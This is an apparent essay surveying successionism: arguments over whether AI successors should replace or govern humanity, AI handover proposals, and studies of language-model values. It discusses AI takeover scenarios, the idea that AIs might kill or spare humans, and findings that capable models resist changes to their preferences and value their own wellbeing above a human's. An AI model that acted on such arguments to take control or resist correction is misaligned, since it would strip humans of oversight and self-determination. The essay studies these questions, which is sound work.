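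Faggella would put the inventive AIs first. He thinks an "eternal hominid kingdom", in which humans stay in charge for ever, would leave the good unexplored and life exposed to disaster. But he speaks warmly of love, cooking and creative work, and the unchanging human culture would contain all three, so he would probably put that second. The repeated moment has bliss, which he wants, but nothing to explore, and the paperclips and the noise have nothing he wants.

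Yudkowsky can serve as an example of alignment researchers with cosmopolitan values. On the Arbital page, he says they would be fine with a "weird and wonderful" civilisation of non-organic beings who enjoyed their daily lives in ways we couldn't understand. He would be disappointed by a human culture with nothing left to learn, but would think it much better than a single experience repeated, which he regards as nearly worthless.

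The writer Erik Hoel is a partisan of humanity who, in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, treats it as a basic moral principle that a future has worth for us only if we can recognise it as human. He argues that a mind able to copy itself without limit would think nothing of the murder of one copy, so our ethics could no longer judge its world. An unchanging culture isn't his ideal, since he wants free humans spreading through the galaxy, but it is the only one of the five that contains humans. Faggella told Koetsier that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy takes a similar position and wouldn't count even immensely valuable posthuman experience.

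| Future | Selectionist | Faggella | Yudkowsky | Hoel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | all equal | 4th= | 4th= | 2nd= |
| Noise | all equal | 4th= | 4th= | 2nd= |
| Repeated bliss | all equal | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd= |
| Inventive AIs | all equal | 1st | 1st | 2nd= |
| Unchanging humans | all equal | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |

Faggella, a leading successionist, and Yudkowsky, a leading writer on the dangers of AI, rank the futures the same way. The table can't show how much better each thinks one future is than another, and Yudkowsky has said only that he would welcome strange minds, not that he would give up living humans to get them. Even so, the shared ranking is what we would expect if step 5 were true of Faggella.

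The rankings also show what a successor has to be like. Anyone who rejects the paperclips must want something besides order, since neatly made paperclips have plenty of it. Rejecting the noise means wanting more than endless variety, and rejecting the repeated moment means wanting more than pleasure. If the successor controls the future, a preference between futures is also a preference between successors, so anyone who rejects the first three futures requires a successor that won't bring them about.

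Some people would accept the third future, which is full of hedonium, an imagined substance arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that some effective altruists consider such a future highly positive. They still reject the paperclips and the noise, so their successor has to meet a standard too. Martin Rees, the cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, has another condition. He thinks we should step aside if the machines are conscious, according to the title Faggella gives their interview in *Martin Rees*.

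If successionists want aligned AI, perhaps many alignment researchers are successionists. One opponent of successionism says that a large part of the AI safety community would accept a sufficiently advanced and aligned AI replacing humanity, and would prefer this to a slower future in which our descendants settled the planets. Nobody has offered a survey to support this, but the rankings make it believable. Faggella reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, is open to a gradual move beyond humanity in the long run if it keeps a core of human values.

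One reply is that a properly aligned AI wouldn't replace anyone. It would prevent deaths, and then leave people to explore the universe themselves, since they enjoy it. That may be true of an AI aligned with what humans want, now or on reflection. An AI aligned with the good would leave the universe to humans only if that were best.

### A disagreement about predictions?

On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky describes people who have learned from history that strangers' ways of life often turn out to have value. When they hear that someone wants to stop AIs from finding their own path, they assume that this person hasn't learned the lesson. Yudkowsky imagines alignment researchers protesting that they grew up on the same science fiction about friendly aliens and mistreated robots, but that a paperclip maximizer wouldn't make a civilisation with that kind of value. The researchers think the other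 side would be just as horrified as they are if it could see and understand what the maximizer did with the universe. He concludes that the two sides differ in their "empirical predictions", not in how widely they care about other minds.

That conflicts with step 6, which says they disagree *only* about values. A simple calculation shows how either could be right. Suppose people have to choose between keeping the unchanging human culture and creating a successor without knowing how it will turn out. Let p be the chance that it creates the inventive AI civilisation, and suppose that otherwise it makes paperclips. Give the inventive civilisation a value of 1, the paperclips 0 and the human culture v. The successor's expected value is

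p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

so creating it is the better choice if p is greater than v.

Two people who both set v at 0.3 will choose differently if one thinks p is 0.6 and the other thinks it is 0.01. They have the same values and make different predictions, as Yudkowsky says. But two people who agree that p is 0.6 will also choose differently if one sets v at 0.3 and the other at 0.9. So we can't tell from people's choices alone whether they disagree about values or predictions.

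Yudkowsky's account fits someone who likes the idea of strange minds and assumes that AIs left alone will become them. It doesn't fit Hoel, who could agree with all of Yudkowsky's predictions about the inventive AIs and still see no worth in their world. Nor does it fit the selectionist, who could think carefully about the paperclips without being horrified.

Faggella is a harder case for both accounts. His ranking matches Yudkowsky's, and he also predicts that a good successor won't come automatically. When a Future of Life Institute interviewer asked whether his view meant racing to build superintelligence, he answered, "Not at all." He and Yudkowsky may still disagree about how likely a careful attempt is to succeed. But Faggella also thinks people have a moral duty to eventually create something beyond themselves, and someone could share his ranking and forecasts without accepting that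 duty.

### May a successor sacrifice people?

In the fourth future, the last humans die peacefully. If the AIs killed them instead, many people who ranked that future first would object, even though it would look exactly the same a million years later.

In his essay *Being nicer than Clippy* ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, separates two fears that people often treat as a single fear of AIs with bad values. One is that AIs will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that AIs will somehow gain power and steer the future by the wrong values. But an AI perfectly aligned with classical utilitarianism, which comes from humans, could also kill everyone, because it implies in theory that human bodies would be better used as raw material for hedonium.

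To examine the second fear by itself, Carlsmith imagines a growing group of people who love paperclips. They are kind, obey the law, and spend their spare money on paperclips, which they stack in their gardens or, if they are very rich, in warehouses. A liberal society would leave these people alone, as it does stamp collectors. Carlsmith thinks a powerful visitor to a whole civilisation of peaceful paperclip makers should also mostly leave it alone, even if the visitor could easily turn its factories to something better. He stresses that he isn't predicting misaligned AIs will be so peaceful.

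His example shows that a ranking of futures doesn't determine what people may do to bring about the best one. Two people could agree that a universe of inventive minds is better than a universe of paperclips, but disagree about whether the paperclip makers' wishes should stop anyone from creating the better one.

Alexander makes a related point in *Should The Future Be Human?* He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with their own hopes, and they are more advanced than we are. He bets that even Larry Page would want humanity to fight back, and argues that aliens willing to do this aren't as superior as they think. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace us by force.

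### Who should steer?

Some people in AI safety complain that critics confuse them with successionists. A distinction that spread in 2026 separates successionists from handoverists. Successionists think AIs should take over even if that means killing humans or overriding their interests. Handoverists put human interests first, but think aligned AIs in control might serve those interests best. Handoverists see the state mainly as a provider of services such as public order, and would be as willing to automate a legislature as rubbish collection if machines did the job better.

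One of their proposals is to make AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person. Democracies resist coups because a president who wants to be a dictator needs workers and soldiers, who may refuse. If AIs replace both, whoever commands the AI soldiers can seize power. Requiring several officials to approve each order wouldn't solve this, because the officials could conspire. Other proposals would let voters elect an AI as president, or give every citizen an AI delegate. The delegate would vote as a smarter and better-informed version of the citizen would, and would spend thousands of hours negotiating with other people's delegates. Citizens could overrule their delegates.

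Successionism, broadly defined, includes views about steering, so support for an elected AI president might count as a mild form of it. But none of these AIs needs to care about novelty or growth, and they hold power for the sake of humans. The charge that successionists disguise human tastes as cosmic goods is therefore not an objection to them.

The dispute reached the general press in November 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, think humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, opposed giving AI control of society, as Sam Altman of OpenAI had earlier that month. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes Amodei's denial.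 He wrote that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", and that he wouldn't give up self-determination even for a more efficient government. He has no such objection in principle to an AI that drives a car or designs a drug.

Amodei's argument doesn't depend on what the AI values. It would apply to an AI that wanted exactly what its citizens wanted and understood their needs better than they did, so better alignment wouldn't answer it. A handoverist could reply that voters who freely elected an AI would be exercising self-determination, at least until they wanted to remove it and couldn't.

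Humans might also lose control without anyone deciding that they should. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes a company whose AIs do almost everything better than people can, and whose human managers only slow it down. Competition pushes its owners to hand control to the AIs, and the same happens across the economy until markets serve the demands of machines as much as those of people. Ball calls this expected end of human primacy the silent consensus because people in the industry rarely say it aloud.

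In December, one critic of handover argued that the AI companies have no workable alternative to it. In the critic's view, the companies' leaders know that the public doesn't want a handover, so they talk about democracy and hope that humans and wiser AIs will work something out together. Not building superintelligence is the only other plan the critic knows of that is no worse. Boaz Barak wants to use monitoring and trustworthy AIs to keep untrustworthy ones too weak to endanger the world, but he agrees that this won't happen on the current path.

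Even people who like the word "successor" can want humans to steer the future. In *Joe Carlsmith*, Faggella says his interviews explore which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future", but Carlsmith's answer is a wiser civilisation that uses AI as a set of tools.

### Should values stay fixed?

Two successionists could build the same successor, one that loves discovery, and disagree only about whether to let its values change. Suppose that after ten thousand years of thought it decides that silent contemplation is better. It has then failed the successionist who wanted endless novelty, but for the one who wanted it to find out what is good, this might be its greatest discovery.

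Opponents of successionism face the same choice. Hoel needs values to stay recognisable, while Yudkowsky expects them to change through reflection and wants the standards that guide reflection to come from humans. Others would accept any change that each generation approved of when it happened, but approval may come only afterwards. One reader, discussing gradual change, wrote that their 2010 self would have been horrified by their 2025 values and had fought for months against becoming that way, yet they had no regrets. A rule requiring approval beforehand would have prevented this change, but if later approval is enough, almost anything is permitted, including successful brainwashing.

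These disputes cast doubt on step 6. Its defenders could answer that self-government, the right to life and openness to change are human values too, so people who argue about them are still arguing about which human values count. That is fair, but it broadens the step to cover almost every moral disagreement. The step still doesn't cover disagreements about what AIs will do by default, which neither side could win by showing that its values were better. For example, Yudkowsky expects an AI with randomly chosen goals to achieve almost none of the value it could, even by the most broad-minded standard. One reader of his work doubts that alien values would look so empty, and imagines an AI whose paperclips are all different, each standing for an important moment or idea.

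### Accepting whatever wins

Only people with no standard for successors escape step 5 entirely. They would accept whatever wins, so they aren't asking for an AI aligned with anything.

It is hard to find anyone who holds this view. *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes an effective accelerationist website whose writers have "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". But someone without that affinity can still care whether the future contains only paperclips, and in his own manifesto Verdon wants life and intelligence to continue. According to a reader who has followed his arguments, Verdon expects future AIs to be sentient and would be unhappy with a universe without sentience.

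*The Last Paperclip*, a short story, tries to make the best case for a similar idea, that a superintelligent AI is "aligned by definition" if all we want is for it to be interesting. Its author doesn't recommend building a paperclip maximizer. Even this idea includes a standard that a superintelligent AI could fail to meet, by being boring.

A consistent selectionist couldn't call one successor worthier than another, or say that succession would make the world better. If governments banned advanced AI and enforced the ban forever, humans would have won the competition, and the selectionist would have to accept that as readily as a galaxy of machines. So selectionism gives nobody a reason to speed AI up, or to do anything else before the result is known.

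A more attractive reply appeals to tolerance. Someone might think that AIs, if they turn out to be persons, are entitled to live as they like, just as grown children may choose careers their parents find boring. This person could accept a society of AIs that only made paperclips, and wouldn't be asking for AIs with any particular goals.

They would still care about how the AIs behaved, because a tolerant society doesn't let its members kill their neighbours or take their land. That is also a demand for alignment, but with rules of conduct instead of goals. And tolerance would entitle the AIs only to their own share of the universe. A society that tolerates paperclip makers hasn't agreed to be replaced by them, just as a parent who lets a daughter choose her own career hasn't agreed to give her the house.

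## Would AI come to value growth without being made to?

Capable AIs might come to value growth whatever their makers do. If so, successionists who want a successor that loves discovery would get one without anyone having to align it.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued against this hope in 2023. He would be happy with a future full of artificial minds having fun in ways he could hardly understand, but he thinks that wish is a human one. People have selfish desires, such as his own preference for vanilla ice cream over chocolate, and broad ones, such as wanting everyone, including aliens, to enjoy whatever they enjoy. Other minds don't have to share the broad desires, even though those desires are about them. Being fond of an ant queen won't make her fond of people. So Soares thinks that if humans want AIs to care about minds of every kind, someone has to work out how to make them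 care.

He suspects that many people who object to alignment, including Sutton, expect AIs to have this broad concern automatically. He says he was mostly stating his position, with little argument for it.

### Would the AIs' future be dull?

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, agreed that AIs might not care about other minds by default. But he thought Soares had misunderstood people like Hanson and Sutton. As Christiano saw it, they believe that humans and AIs will probably want different things, and that humans would prefer a universe shaped by human wishes. Even so, they think humans shouldn't make huge sacrifices to get one, or keep AIs as slaves forever, because humans wouldn't want to be treated that way if the positions were reversed. They also think people alive today have benefited from ancestors who let values change, willingly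 or not.

On this view, stories about paperclips are misleading because they portray whatever AIs bring about as sterile. Evolution gave humans a jumble of arbitrary desires. If training gives AIs a similar jumble, their projects might seem senseless to humans but still be as varied as human ones.

Soares said this was probably a better summary than he could have written, and that he had written one of his parables to answer this point. Christiano thought the parable worked only because the AI's goals still sounded silly and because the AI killed everyone while pursuing them.

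The view Christiano describes holds that humans should be fair to minds that want something else, so it doesn't depend on AIs valuing growth. That protects it from Soares's objection, but it no longer includes the claim that the successor would do better than humans. Christiano reports asking Sutton, who agreed that uploaded humans would be better heirs than powerful AIs if everything else were equal. So Sutton apparently accepts that something might be lost.

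Much of the exchange was about a smaller question, whether an AI that took over would care enough about humans to let them live. Christiano pointed out that humans use more than a millionth of their resources to help creatures too weak to bargain with them, and that humans are the only very intelligent species anyone has observed. An AI might need only a trillionth of its resources to leave people a decent life, and he saw no good reason to be confident that AIs would care too little to do that.

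Soares replied that most of the many ways of caring about the weak would turn out badly. For example, an AI might grant people's wishes so readily that only the most careful survived. Christiano answered that someone who is trying to help normally tries something else if those being helped hate it. Soares became slightly more open to the idea that an AI would keep humans around in some altered form.

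Christiano's argument from a single case works less well for growth. He noted himself that we can't conclude AIs will like art because humans do, since we picked art as our example only because we like it. He thought kindness was different, since any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will kill it. Growth looks more like art. Also, only a species that explores a great deal will ever build an AI and ask whether it will value growth, so every species that asks will find that it is curious itself, even if curious minds are rare.

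### Inheriting it from humans

AIs might love growth because they learned to from us. Robin Hanson (2026), in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, argues that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. He counts future AIs as literal descendants because, in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are the later things it causes that share its tendencies. Genes can pass on tendencies, but so can culture, which Hanson thinks has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years. By this definition, a novel that inspires similar novels has descendants, and so, briefly, does a pebble that knocks other pebbles down a slope. Hanson considers AIs more worthy heirs because they are inheriting nearly everything they can from human culture.

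One reader objected that calling AIs "descendants" doesn't make people feel about them as they do about their children. That is a fair reply to the claim that people should indulge AIs. Whether AIs would come to value growth depends on which parts of human culture they inherit, and how. They could inherit culture without inheriting desires, as a novel carries its author's style but doesn't want anything. Human culture also includes sermons on contentment and many people who want things to stay as they are.

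Training on human culture would make alignment unnecessary only if it gave AIs human values as well as knowledge of them. A love of growth would have to be one of the values they held strongly, and it would have to survive further training by engineers and any redesign by the AIs themselves.

Someone can know a value without holding it, as a con artist knows what an honest person would do. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested language models for both. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write actions that expressed each of ten values from a standard psychological theory, which gave them 15,000 multiple-choice questions. When they named a value and asked four models to pick the action that expressed it, the models were right 88.7% of the time on average, so they know human values well.

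The researchers also let ten models choose freely and compared their choices with their answers to a questionnaire about their values. The average correlation was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. But 47 people who took the same tests scored 0.41, so a weak match hardly proves that someone has no values. It does mean that a questionnaire is a poor way to find out what those values are. With that caveat, most of the models rated self-direction highly on the questionnaire but gave low ratings to "stimulation", the theory's name for novelty and excitement.

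Hanson could also take encouragement from how closely the models' average choices matched the average human choices, with a correlation of 0.99. But language models wrote the options, and if the actions that expressed a love of power mostly looked like bad advice, any sensible adviser would have avoided them.

The models' answers also agreed almost completely, while people's answers varied enormously. Some of that difference is probably noise, because each person answered only about a hundred questions and each model answered thousands. But *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which used large social surveys, found that advanced models don't reflect the diversity of human values. If Hanson was right that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, an heir with average human tastes might not care much about endless discovery.

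### Do language models favour growth?

One experiment seems to show that AI models do come to value growth without being made to. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave three models 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit, each with two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped the 2,288 values into four families: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. They then counted how often each model chose one family over another.

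All three models chose exploration and growth significantly more often than security or benevolence, and about as often as achievement. Benevolence came last. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged, so the models weren't just picking whichever option came first.

But the growth in these dilemmas is the personal growth of the person asking for advice. A careers adviser who tells everyone to take the exciting job doesn't necessarily want a universe full of discovery, and doesn't bear the consequences if the job goes badly. The experiment also didn't compare the models with human advisers, who might have given the same advice. Its result fits badly with the questionnaire in *Knowing But Not Doing*, on which models rated benevolence among their highest values.

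In ordinary use, models mostly show the values of a good assistant. Huang, Durmus and colleagues studied 308,210 conversations between people and Anthropic's Claude models from one week in February 2025 in *Values in the Wild* (2025). They had Claude label every consideration that seemed to guide a response, which produced 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. Labels such as "intellectual curiosity" and "personal growth" also appeared, but Claude tended to talk about growth when the user already cared about it.

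The researchers stress that they were describing patterns in Claude's responses, not properties inside the model, so Claude may express a value without holding it. Claude also labelled its own answers, which may have biased the labels towards helpfulness.

### Do the preferences fit together?

If a model really holds a value, its choices should make sense together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. In their model, each event has an average score μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers, and the probability of choosing x over y is

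P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. If x scores one point higher than y and each has a variance of 0.5, a model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The scores explained the choices of more capable models better than those of less capable ones. The largest models made circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in less than 1% of the cases tested. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with their highest score more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems of their own as they grow.

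A harder test gave a less clear-cut result. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reasoned that someone who chooses a small improvement in a city's air over a new museum should also choose a large improvement over the museum. They took 100 of the earlier study's events and wrote six variations on each, three better and three worse. They had each model compare all seven versions with the same 30 alternatives, which made 3,000 tests, one for each pairing of an event with an alternative. A model passed a test if it never became less likely to choose the event as the event got better.

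| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Even a single small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure on this test, so these figures don't show that the models choose at random. But the largest model did worse than the middle one, which casts doubt on the idea that coherent values appear simply because models get larger. Giving a model time to think helped more than making it larger.

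A model that says it loves discovery could also easily be wrong, because models are unreliable at reporting their own reasons. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between options such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four qualities. A simple formula fitted to a model's earlier choices predicted its new ones 80% of the time. But the quality the model named as most important was the most important one in the formula only 61% of the time.

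None of these experiments tests whether a model would do what the starlings did, which was to give up food for information they couldn't use. A method developed by Mazeika and colleagues could help. They described situations that lead to good or bad outcomes with various probabilities, and found that larger models valued each situation roughly according to its likely outcomes. The pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. Researchers could adapt this method to growth by describing discoveries that lead to nothing else and checking whether a model still chooses them.

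Today's models can describe the love of discovery and often recommend it to others, but nobody has shown that they value discovery as an end. They could, since human culture is full of people who want knowledge for its own sake, and an AI that faithfully inherited that culture would want it in the same way. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* goes further and claims that a superintelligence descended from language models would have the deep structure of human values built into it.

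Whether that structure would last depends on how engineers build later systems. Some researchers think today's models behave well mainly because they learned by imitating people, and expect imitation to matter less as developers rely more on rewarding results. A system that learned only from rewards might inherit very little of that structure.

Even if AIs fully inherited the love of growth from humans, that wouldn't refute the claim in step 3 of the charge that most possible minds would lack it. It would show that machines that learn from humans can pick up a human value. The machines also wouldn't have come to value growth on their own, because people chose to train them on human writing.

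### Surviving the competition

Competition might lead AIs to love growth even without human culture. If AIs compete for resources over a long period, those that stop learning will probably lose to those that don't. But as with novelty, competition gives an AI a reason to learn only what is useful.

An AI that also wanted useless knowledge would be at a disadvantage. Suppose two groups of AIs start with equal resources. One reinvests all its gains and grows by 10% a year. The other spends a tenth of its gains on discoveries that it enjoys but can't use, so it grows by 9%. After 100 years the first group is about 2.5 times as large as the second, and after 500 years it is nearly 100 times as large. Some of the discoveries might turn out to be useful, which would narrow the gap or even reverse it. Selection would then favour curiosity only to the extent that it helped the group grow.

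A patient AI could avoid the disadvantage by acting just like its rivals until it had secured its resources, and then exploring for pleasure. But it would have to spend effort making sure that its later versions and successors still loved discovery. A rival that didn't care what its successors valued could skip those checks and try riskier designs. Long competition could therefore gradually remove a love of growth, along with any other fixed value.

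Competition would also wear away an AI's devotion to paperclips. For that reason, one proponent of this argument thinks continuing competition makes the most sterile futures less likely. The same proponent guesses that a future run by the AIs this competition produced would be about a tenth as good as one in which humans stayed in control.

Nick Bostrom described some worse possibilities in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one, minds that run on computers can replace parts of themselves with standard modules that do the same work more efficiently. The minds that replace more of themselves outcompete the rest, until no conscious minds remain. Their society might still contain structures more intricate than anything that exists today, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. In Bostrom's other scenario, minds that do nothing but work outcompete those that spend time on art, humour,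 games and friendship. Humans may have evolved some of these activities to show off their abilities, and minds that could inspect each other's abilities directly would no longer need to show off.

Bostrom didn't predict that either scenario would happen. The first requires consciousness to be dispensable. If some kinds of thinking can't be done as efficiently without it, selection would keep it. But the scenario is a serious problem for anyone who values complexity and assumes that minds come with it, because selection could produce complexity without minds.

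Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level that could control harmful competition. That might protect the love of discovery, but only if the singleton valued it, and there would be no competition to ensure that it did. Some of his critics reply that even a sole ruler of the galaxy would have to become more intelligent, because it would face breakdowns, vast distances and surprises, and would lose control of its parts if it stagnated, as empires have. They may be right, but a singleton that only wanted paperclips would have the same reasons to become more intelligent.

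*Attractor Basins* claims that complex systems tend towards cooperation and that a paperclip maximizer would be a pathological exception. But cooperation need not bring novelty or growth. Honeybees cooperate very well, and their colonies have been doing much the same things for millions of years.

Selection can turn a means into an end, as it did with human curiosity. Competition might likewise lead AIs to enjoy discovery for its own sake if it shaped them while they were still poor planners. But that enjoyment would have to survive later competition, when AIs might no longer need it.

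### Would clever minds agree about what is good?

The remaining hope is that AIs will reason their way to the right values. An apparent obstacle is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that a mind's intelligence doesn't fix its goals. People use the name for two claims. The weaker is that a brilliant mind devoted to making paperclips is possible. The stronger, which Yudkowsky has also set out, is that such a mind needn't be twisted or inefficient, and that designing it would involve no special difficulty beyond that of making paperclips. Neither implies that training will produce all goals equally often, which defenders of the thesis call obviously false. A successionist could accept both claims and still expect the AIs people actually build to end up with similar values.

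An AI could find its goal pointless only if it had some other standard to judge the goal by. This is a problem for the usual argument that AI would come to value growth without being made to. According to that argument, a mind far cleverer than any human would notice that its love of paperclips was an accident of training, and would realise that paperclips weren't worth making.

A mind might have to rethink its goal as it learned more. One that wanted diamonds would have to decide what counted as a diamond once it understood atoms, and whether a simulated diamond was good enough. But it could answer such questions in many ways, and it isn't clear why every answer should lead it to value growth.

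Minds with different starting points do converge on many beliefs, because acting on false beliefs leads to failure. If an AI is wrong about gravity, its rockets crash. But if it is right about gravity and wants to make paperclips, its rockets can carry paperclip factories without crashing. Growing intelligence therefore puts pressure on an AI's beliefs but not on its goals.

Moral realists can reply that goodness is something to have true beliefs about, and that careful reasoning might correct mistakes about it, as it does in mathematics. For this to give successionists what they want, four things would have to be true:

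- There are truths about what is good that don't depend on anyone's attitudes.
- Capable minds will discover them.
- Minds that discover them will act on them.
- One of these truths is that growth is good in itself.

If each of these four claims has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%. Orthogonality casts doubt most directly on the third, because an AI could conclude that growth is good, and argue for it well, without wanting growth.

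The fourth is also far from obvious. Some people who expect advanced AIs to agree about values think the AIs will agree on maximising the positive experiences of sentient beings. That could lead to a universe of endlessly repeated bliss. Successionists who want the successor to do whatever is truly good would have to welcome that result, but those who want growth would not get what they wanted.

Language models do seem to be converging. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences, even across companies, but they suspect this is because the models learned from much the same data. Some of the preferences also don't look like moral insight. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

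More capable models were also less willing to accept large changes to their preferences. If this trend continues, thinking for longer may not change an AI's values very much.

An AI with the right starting point might still come to value growth through reflection. If it had absorbed human standards for judging values, it might examine its curiosity, approve of it and decide to keep it, as many thoughtful people have. It would then value discovery for its own sake. But anyone who builds such an AI because it will probably reach that conclusion is already trying to align it.

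## Could a successor be good in ways no human can recognise?

Some successionists deny that they want a successor to realise their own values. They hope it will discover goods that no human has thought of, and they would be disappointed if it only produced more of what people already like. This is a serious reply to step 5 of the charge, because nobody can align an AI with a value that nobody holds yet.

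### From the crab to the human

A successor might enjoy goods that are as far beyond humans as some human goods are beyond horseshoe crabs. Horseshoe crabs find food, avoid danger and mate, but none has ever enjoyed a joke or wondered how old the Earth is, and no amount of teaching would show them what they were missing.

Faggella has made this argument with several creatures in the crab's place. He used a sea snail when he spoke to the Future of Life Institute in May 2024. He told Koetsier that people experience far more richness than an amino acid does, and that there is presumably as much again above them. The argument goes like this:

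- Humans can enjoy goods that a horseshoe crab can't.
- They can do so because their minds are more capable.
- A successor's mind could exceed a human's by as much as a human's exceeds a crab's.
- So a successor could probably enjoy goods that humans can't.

The conclusion is about what a successor *could* enjoy. A successor might be capable of enjoying something better than love and still spend its time making paperclips. Faggella accepts this. He told the Future of Life Institute that an unconscious AI that consumed stars in pursuit of one narrow goal would be an unworthy successor, however brilliant its methods.

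People who build AI disagree about whether the gap between humans and a successor would resemble the gap between crabs and humans. The Harvard Gazette's *Is there a philosopher in the house?* (2026) reports a debate between Jackson Kernion of Anthropic, who thinks the human mind is not different in kind from a reptile's, and Ken Archer of Microsoft, who thinks reason sets it apart. If Archer is right, humans have a capacity that crabs lack, and a successor might be able to explain its discoveries to us even if we could never have made them ourselves.

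Faggella's descriptions of higher goods start from familiar ones. He described to Koetsier a tiny computer in which someone could live through a trillion years of bliss in about six hours. His examples of this bliss were writing Shakespeare's best sonnet, falling in love and eating ice cream, all multiplied a thousandfold in directions we have no words for. He is aware of the difficulty, and told the Future of Life Institute that monkeys trying to picture what humans might achieve would think of bigger bananas.

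### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had made humans do what ants want, and he writes short memoirs by those humans. In one, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. They never study disease, because ants have no concept of it, so they can do nothing when an epidemic destroys the colonies. In another, they have identified a deadly fungus but may only take actions that ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from the nest, but they can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

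Giving the humans more freedom causes other problems. Humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters breed them on enormous farms, release them beside the ants' nests and spear them. Humans who regard the ant hill as sacred, but may change anything else, cover Mars with laboratories and expand through the galaxy to protect the hill, while the ants stay on Earth and never learn what a planet is.

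If the humans in these memoirs did only what ants could conceive of, they would have no medicine, mathematics or music. A successor that did only what humans can conceive of might miss just as much. Conitzer doesn't draw a successionist conclusion, though, or take a side on whether AI should be free. He asks only whether the ants could have got what *they* wanted.

The ants couldn't understand an antifungal drug, but it would help them survive, which they already try to do. Likewise, people can want an AI to cure cancer by a method they will never understand, and this needs no values beyond human ones. Music is a better model for what successionists hope to find, because it serves no purpose that an ant has. But we regret its absence from the memoirs because we are human, and an ant that could read them would be upset about the fungus without minding the lack of music.

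### The recognition dilemma

Suppose a successor says it has found something far better than anything humans know, and that it will devote the galaxy to it. If people can recognise that this thing is good, they must be judging it by a standard of their own, so the successor has met a human standard. If they can't, they have no more reason to welcome it than to welcome a galaxy of paperclips, which a paperclip maximizer would also rate above anything humans know.

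If moral realism is true, something could be good even if no human would ever see why. But people deciding whether to build a successor would still need some evidence that it would produce that good rather than something worthless, such as paperclips.

Humans might have indirect evidence of a good they can't experience. A colour-blind man can shuffle red and green cards that look the same to him and ask several friends to sort them separately. If they all make the same two piles, he has good evidence of a difference he can't see. Humans might similarly learn that many artificial minds independently prized an experience humans couldn't have. To conclude that the experience was good, humans would also need a principle, such as that whatever conscious beings treasure after careful thought is good. That principle is a human standard, but it puts almost no limits on what the experience would be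 like.

Faggella's own tests for a worthy successor also rely on human standards. He told the Future of Life Institute that he might hand over "the keys" to an AI that could explain ideas humans would never have discovered, describe its goals, and produce a spaceship or a plate of tuna tartare out of thin air. He would also want it to feed his brain samples of its experience, which would be as far from his ordinary experience as his is from a gerbil's. He calls the definition of a worthy successor "intentionally subjective", and he could check each of these things for himself. People can also understand Scott Alexander's conditions in *Should The Future Be Human?*, such as the condition that the AIs be distinct individuals rather than a single hive mind.

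The samples of experience are the most interesting test, but also the easiest to fake. A drug can make a dull thought seem profound, and someone who has taken fentanyl often enough will keep choosing it. An AI that could write directly to the brain could presumably make any experience seem profound or make people keep choosing it. A careful tester would at least wait until the effect had worn off, then ask whether the experience still seemed valuable to someone who no longer craved it.

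John Stuart Mill proposed a related test in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He thought the higher of two pleasures is the one that people who know both would choose. No human has ever lived as a crab, so we can't strictly apply the test even to the comparison that Faggella's argument begins with. A successor that had lived both a human life and its own might be the first qualified to judge between them. But a paperclip maximizer could also simulate a human life in perfect detail and still prefer paperclips, so Mill's test works only with judges whose preferences we already have some reason to trust.

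### Extending the pattern

Successionists could answer that they can infer from the past that higher goods exist, without needing to recognise them. Whenever minds have become more capable, they have gained new goods, so the next increase in capability will probably bring more.

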